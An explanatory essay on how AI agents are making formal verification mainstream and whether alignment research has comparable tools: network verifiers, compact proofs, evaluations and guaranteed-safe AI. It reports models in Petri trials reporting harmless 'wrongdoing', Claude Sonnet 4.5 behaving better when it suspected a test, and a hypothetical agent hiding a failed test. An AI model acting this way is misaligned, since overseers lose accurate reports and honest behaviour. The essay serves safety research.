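In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He wrote that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. If agents make proofs cheap, verification could be worthwhile for more software. AI-written code also creates a new need for proofs because people would rather not review it all. Kleppmann expected writing specifications to become the hard part, but thought it was "vastly easier" than writing proofs. He suspected that the main obstacle would soon be culture.

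Eleven months later, Keles agrees that verification has gone mainstream, but has little confidence in a system merely because someone calls it verified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code used a few short prompts to have Claude formalize some of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call the result good news but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. In their view, now that proofs take less effort, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

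*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits an objection that Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised in the late 1970s. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, discussing and reusing it, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. An LCF-style kernel largely resolves the objection for the proofs, but people still need to read the definitions.

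The seL4 specifications took far less time than the proofs, which counts against the idea that specification was always the larger job. But most of the work on the design proof went into invariants, which the team had to find as well as prove. Nobody recorded the effort of finding and proving them separately, so it isn't clear how much an agent would have saved. The xv6 project suggests that agents would have done most of the proving, while people would still have had to supply the central ideas. But the xv6 agents also made useful proposals for those ideas, and the project used its most capable models for design, so this division of labor may not last.

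The savings are clearest in maintenance. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times, each time for a new version of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, whereas even small changes to seL4 had taken days of human work. The longest update took 12.2 hours, because the code had gained a new check and the specification had to change. Strengthening a specification was still slow for the agents, since each attempt took about an hour and exposed one more problem.

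Having agents write proofs also changes which tools matter. Agents can readily write tedious scripts, so the xv6 project replaced some general tactics with long, specific proofs that Rocq could check faster. Checking everything still took 81 minutes on 24 processor cores. An agent later translated the development into Lean, where it was half as long and compiled about five times as fast. One of the researchers barely noticed the switch. The choice of prover and the comfort of its proof language mattered much less than they had when people wrote proofs by hand, while the kernel, the models and the speed of checking mattered at least as much as before.

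The next large verification may therefore be limited by the lack of an agreed account of what the software should do. A compiler has an unusually clear one, and the seL4 team could write their own because they were designing the kernel. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice its meaning is whatever CPython, the standard implementation, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy CPython's functions into Lean and test each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything. By November they had covered 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory, which is clearly unintended. When the behavior is merely odd, a proof can establish what CPython does, but Python's developers have to decide whether that behavior is correct.

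## Does alignment research have comparable tools?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A misaligned system can be highly capable and still deceive its users or cheat on its tasks.

Proof assistants gave software verification four things: a checker whose verdict nearly everyone accepts, results that other people can build on, shared libraries, and automation that can improve without making the results less trustworthy. Alignment research has shared libraries and a good deal of automation. But it has a trusted checker only for narrow properties of fairly small neural networks, and very few of its results combine the way theorems do. (This comparison with LCF-style provers is an inference from how the tools work. The people who build them seldom draw it, though some cite proof assistants as a model.)

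### Bounding the output of a neural network

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A network's behavior depends on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts automatically, so a reader can't look up in source code why the network gives a particular answer. Verifiers treat the network as a large formula and try to bound its output.

The formula consists of simple units called neurons. Each one adds up its inputs, weighted by parameters, and then usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a network with two such neurons sets the speed y of a motor from a sensor reading x:

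```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(−x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

An engineer wants to be sure that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The easiest method is to calculate with ranges. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to rule out values above 1.5, because it allows both neurons to be 1 at once. That can't happen, since h1 is 1 only when x = 1, and then h2 is 0.

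A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line, which keeps track of x:

```
h1 ≤ (1 + x) / 2
h2 ≤ (1 − x) / 2
-----------------
y  ≤ 1
```

Adding the two lines cancels x and proves the property. If the lines are not tight enough, the verifier can split the problem into cases. For x ≥ 0, h2 is 0 and y = x, and for x < 0, h1 is 0 and y = −x, so y is at most 1 in both cases. Each case is easy, but n neurons can produce up to 2^n cases, so verifiers use the lines to settle many cases at once and split only where necessary.

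### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 problems. The networks and properties varied widely:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The controlled system is stable |
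| Sentence classifier for chatbots | 4,000 | Rephrasing a sentence doesn't change its class |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice follows ten safety rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

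Language models are much larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16. Like most language models, it is a transformer. The vision transformers in the competition had less than a millionth as many parameters, and their designers had made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them.

The properties are a bigger problem than the size. Most of them concern small changes to an input, whereas alignment researchers want to know things such as whether a model deceives people. The sentence classifier comes closest. One version recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A language model helps to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The benchmark's designers took a sentence, generated rephrasings with the same meaning, and drew the smallest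 box around the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The theorem doesn't cover phrasings that land outside the box or the language model that helps produce the numbers.

### Which verifiers produce proofs?

When a neural network verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can run the network on it and see the violation. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a verdict of "proved" usually comes with no evidence. Users have to trust the verifier, as they did with PVS.

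That trust is not always justified. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, had 94. Rounding adds to the problem because a network's output can differ slightly between programs. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules that reduce this problem but can't remove it for outputs very close to the limit.

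According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying neural network verifiers directly would be close to infeasible because they are large, complex programs. The alternative is to let the verifier search and have a small program check what it finds, as LCF-style provers do with outside tools. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how the verifier Marabou records its case splits as a tree. A checker goes through the tree and confirms by simple arithmetic that each case is impossible.

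The first proof checker for Marabou, a neural network verifier, was built into Marabou itself. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with its own interactive prover, and used that prover to prove the checker correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). They hope proof assistants will one day call neural network verifiers as they already call SMT solvers.

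*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* goes further by defining one proof format for several verifiers and extending two leading ones to produce it. For the two-neuron network, the proof would list two cases, h1 switched on and h1 switched off. The checker confirms that the listed cases cover every possibility, then uses a solver for linear inequalities to test whether y > 1.5 is possible in either case. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for each of the top verifiers, and it handled networks with millions of parameters.

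This is less than an LCF kernel provides, because users still have to trust the solver, a large commercial program. The proofs can also become very long, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) says limits the use of such verifiers. Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition. Proofs are optional for now, and the organizers describe requiring them from all tools as a longer-term goal.

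*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lets a user define, train and analyze a network inside the proof assistant Lean, so there is no risk of proving something about an inaccurate copy instead. But on 30 robustness problems with handwritten digits, bounds found by an outside program settled 13, while the methods running in Lean settled only 6. Even those 6 relied on Lean's fast floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic its kernel can't check. With a precise model of floating-point arithmetic, one stage in training a controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, the usual software.

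### Turning an explanation into a proof

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN don't require an explanation of how a network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find one by working backwards from the parameters to an algorithm that a person can understand. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs.

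The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers found that each network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to most.

There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 17 million, so one can prove the accuracy by running the network on all of them. An explanation makes this unnecessary. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters to the network, and its response to a mixed list can be bounded by its responses to simpler lists with at most three different numbers. There are far fewer of those. The savings were large, but the guarantees became weaker:

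| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of it | 2^21 | 70.2% |

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that computes a lower bound on the true accuracy of any network of this kind from its parameters, together with a mathematical argument that the bound always holds. The second is a run of the program on a particular network. If the explanation is wrong, the bound will be too low to be useful but still valid. Similarly, a bad tactic in an LCF-style prover can waste effort but can't prove anything false.

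The guarantees get weaker because no explanation is complete, and the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is left unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this remainder noise, and found that the worst cases add up quickly from one component to the next, even if the actual noise is small. In one variant, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%. These networks had a single layer, whereas large language models have dozens.

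Later work has mostly used compact proofs to judge explanations. Researchers had published conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned the rival accounts into proofs and found that a new account gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues a related goal, automatically discovering circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a behavior) with provable guarantees.

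This approach is a promising counterpart to a prover kernel because it gives researchers a way to settle disagreements. But it has worked on toy networks with tasks that are easy to specify completely, such as returning the largest number, and nobody has a complete specification of honesty.

### Evaluations and automated audits

Most alignment researchers test models instead of proving things about them. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released a framework for writing evaluations called Inspect in 2024. A minimal evaluation looks like this:

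```
@task
def sums():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(input="What is 17 + 25?", target="42")],
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=includes(),
    )
```

The dataset contains the questions. The solver determines how the model works on them. Here the model answers once, but the solver could also be an agent that uses tools. The scorer checks whether the answer includes "42". Because Inspect separates these parts, a researcher can run the same questions on another model by changing one setting, or replace only the scorer. Inspect also records each run in a standard log that others can read.

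The evaluation organizations METR and Apollo Research have adopted Inspect, and a public collection offers more than a hundred ready-made evaluations for it. This is a counterpart to a shared library because it saves people from rewriting the same code and makes experiments easier to repeat.

Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as the model being tested discovering fraud at the company it works for. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools, and a third scores the conversation for behavior such as deception. Testing an idea this way can take minutes, instead of the days needed to build an evaluation by hand.

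In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean. Anyone who doubts such a result can read the conversation. Petri is therefore useful in the same way as Quickcheck, Isabelle's tool for finding counterexamples. Petri can show that a model misbehaves, but if it finds nothing, the model may still misbehave in a situation that nobody tried.

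Petri also lacks the protection of a prover kernel. Sledgehammer can call any outside prover, however unreliable, because Isabelle checks the proof. If Petri's auditor sets up an unrealistic situation, or its judge misreads a conversation, the error affects the score. People can check samples by hand, but no small program can verify that a score is correct. More powerful automation therefore finds more problems but doesn't necessarily make a clean result more trustworthy.

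### Why passed tests don't add up

The seL4 team could chain their two refinement proofs into one theorem with no further work, because each proof covers every case the other needs.

Suppose one model never reveals a password in 1,000 test conversations, and another never runs a forbidden command in 1,000 test tasks. A company then uses the first model's messages as the second one's instructions. The second model wasn't tested on such messages, so the company has little evidence of how it will respond to them. A theorem that the second model never runs a forbidden command, whatever its instructions, would still apply.

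Testing gives limited assurance, even for a single model. If 1,000 independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 daily failures. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. They aren't if people deliberately try to cause failures or if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

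Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses a case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, the model often wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed the patterns inside the network that represented this suspicion. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so part of its good conduct had depended on suspecting a test.

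Developers still have to combine their evidence. One method is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, cites Petri. Deciding whether a set of test results shows that a system is safe enough takes judgment, and two competent reviewers may disagree. With a formal proof, they could disagree about the specification but not about whether the proof is valid.

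### Shared code for looking inside networks

Interpretability researchers have shared libraries too. TransformerLens, which Nanda started in 2022, lets researchers read or change a model's internal values with a few lines of code. It gives these values the same names across many open models, so an experiment written for one model can often run on another. Other libraries, such as nnsight, serve a similar purpose for larger models.

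These libraries standardize experiments, but not the conclusions researchers draw from them. In Isabelle, a user who imports a theorem about lists can rely on it without reading the proof. But an explanation of one network may not hold for another, or even for a later version of the same one, so the next researcher usually has to test it again. The conflicting accounts of the group networks show that experts can disagree about what they have found even when they study the same small networks.

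In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that his team has moved to work built around tasks that researchers can test on current models. This is reasonable if people need useful results soon, but it is less likely to produce the nearly complete explanations that compact proofs for large models would need.

### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers think alignment should rely much more on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally in the form of a proof that others can check.

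They argue that society already demands high standards of critical infrastructure, and that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. Above some level of risk, they say, developers should have to show that a system is safe, instead of leaving others to show that it isn't. Max Tegmark, who supports this approach, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, saying that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

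The proposal is most convincing where nobody has to understand the AI. Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a power grid and also supplies a certificate, such as a formula for a quantity that always falls until the grid is stable again. Finding this formula may be very hard, but checking it is much easier. Even if the AI were unreliable or hostile, a bad design would fail the check. This is essentially the LCF design, with the AI in place of the tactic. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann makes the connection almost explicitly, listing the small trusted kernels of proof assistants among the achievements to build on.

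Tegmark's group trained a network to add numbers, used a program to extract the algorithm as Python code, and proved in Dafny that this code adds any two numbers correctly. The proof covers the extracted code, not the network, so it helps only if people run the code instead. It is also hard to see how this would work for a language model, which has no known short algorithm.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

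The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the British research agency ARIA. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal. ARIA's chief executive is Kathleen Fisher, who started DARPA's HACMS program.

ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas like energy under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its output. ARIA also intended to fund specialized AI systems that could use the program's tools, but dropped that part shortly before applications closed. According to an interview (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple had come to expect that general-purpose models would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway, and thought the agency would probably fund none of the applicants.

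The £18 million set aside for this went to tools instead. By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director, and the program had also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was becoming less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects that share £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The program is due to end in 2027.

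The tools are still ambitious, and include a common language for models of software, machines and uncertain environments, and a database that accepts a theorem only with a proof. But the main demonstrations now concern software and hardware, where formal specifications are possible. This work is closer to verifying seL4 than to proving that an AI system has good intentions. It could help with alignment indirectly, because a verified sandbox limits what a misaligned agent can do.

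### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. For example, engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain kinds of internal bugs, but it did not show that the landing would succeed. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

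Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA. To prove that it can never produce anything harmful, one would have to predict what an unknown virus does to a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was near the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

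A commenter on Dickson's article replied that its opponents need only a weaker claim than the one Dickson disputes. Proving that a machine can't make certain pathogens requires a reliable way to compare sequences with a list, not a simulated body. seL4 is a good precedent for proving a narrower claim, since its specification doesn't mention harm but the kernel has been useful for building systems that are harder to attack.

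The reply works for known dangers but is weaker for new ones, because a capable AI system might design a pathogen that isn't on the list. One could forbid everything that isn't known to be safe, but this would also block much legitimate research. Dickson's objection therefore leaves room for useful proofs but counts against a general guarantee that an AI system will cause no serious harm.

Dickson also asks how users would know that a proof is about the system they are using. A chatbot's user can't see which model is running on the company's servers. The seL4 team dealt with part of a similar problem by checking the compiled code. For a chatbot, somebody would also have to inspect the servers, so the problem is as much about regulation as proof.

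When Dickson wrote this, AI was becoming useful for proving theorems, but there was little sign that it would help with modeling and specification. The judgment about proofs has held up well, since agents have now written most of the proof of an operating system. The judgment about modeling and specification is less certain because agents have also begun to propose specifications and abstractions, though a software specification is much easier to test than a model of human biology.

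### Would better tools come too early?

A third view is that alignment researchers don't yet agree on what they would want to prove. Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed when one failed. It made a mistake if it misread the results, but it deceived the user if it registered the failure and hid it. The report is the same in both cases, so a definition of deception has to refer to something inside the model, and researchers have no agreed way to identify what a model believes or intends.

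Verification helps only with properties that somebody can state precisely enough for a machine to check. People may find such a definition of alignment, or they may only ever be able to describe it in words that need interpretation. If researchers build tools around a poor definition now, developers may train models to satisfy it and wrongly conclude that the models are safe. The seL4 team did not have this problem, because refinement was already well understood.

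The history of provers suggests that a tool can be useful before researchers settle their definitions. Isabelle was useful before researchers had agreed on a logic, and Norrish and Tuch could test their definitions of C by trying to prove things with them inside provers. Inspect similarly does not depend on any particular definition of deception, so a researcher with a better one can write a new scorer and rerun the old tasks.

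Researchers can also work on properties they can already define. "This agent can't write to files outside its directory" is precise, useful and within reach of existing methods. However, researchers have no agreed rules for deciding whether a model was being deceptive. Isabelle's users disagreed about which logic to use, but once they had chosen one, they agreed on whether a given step followed its rules.
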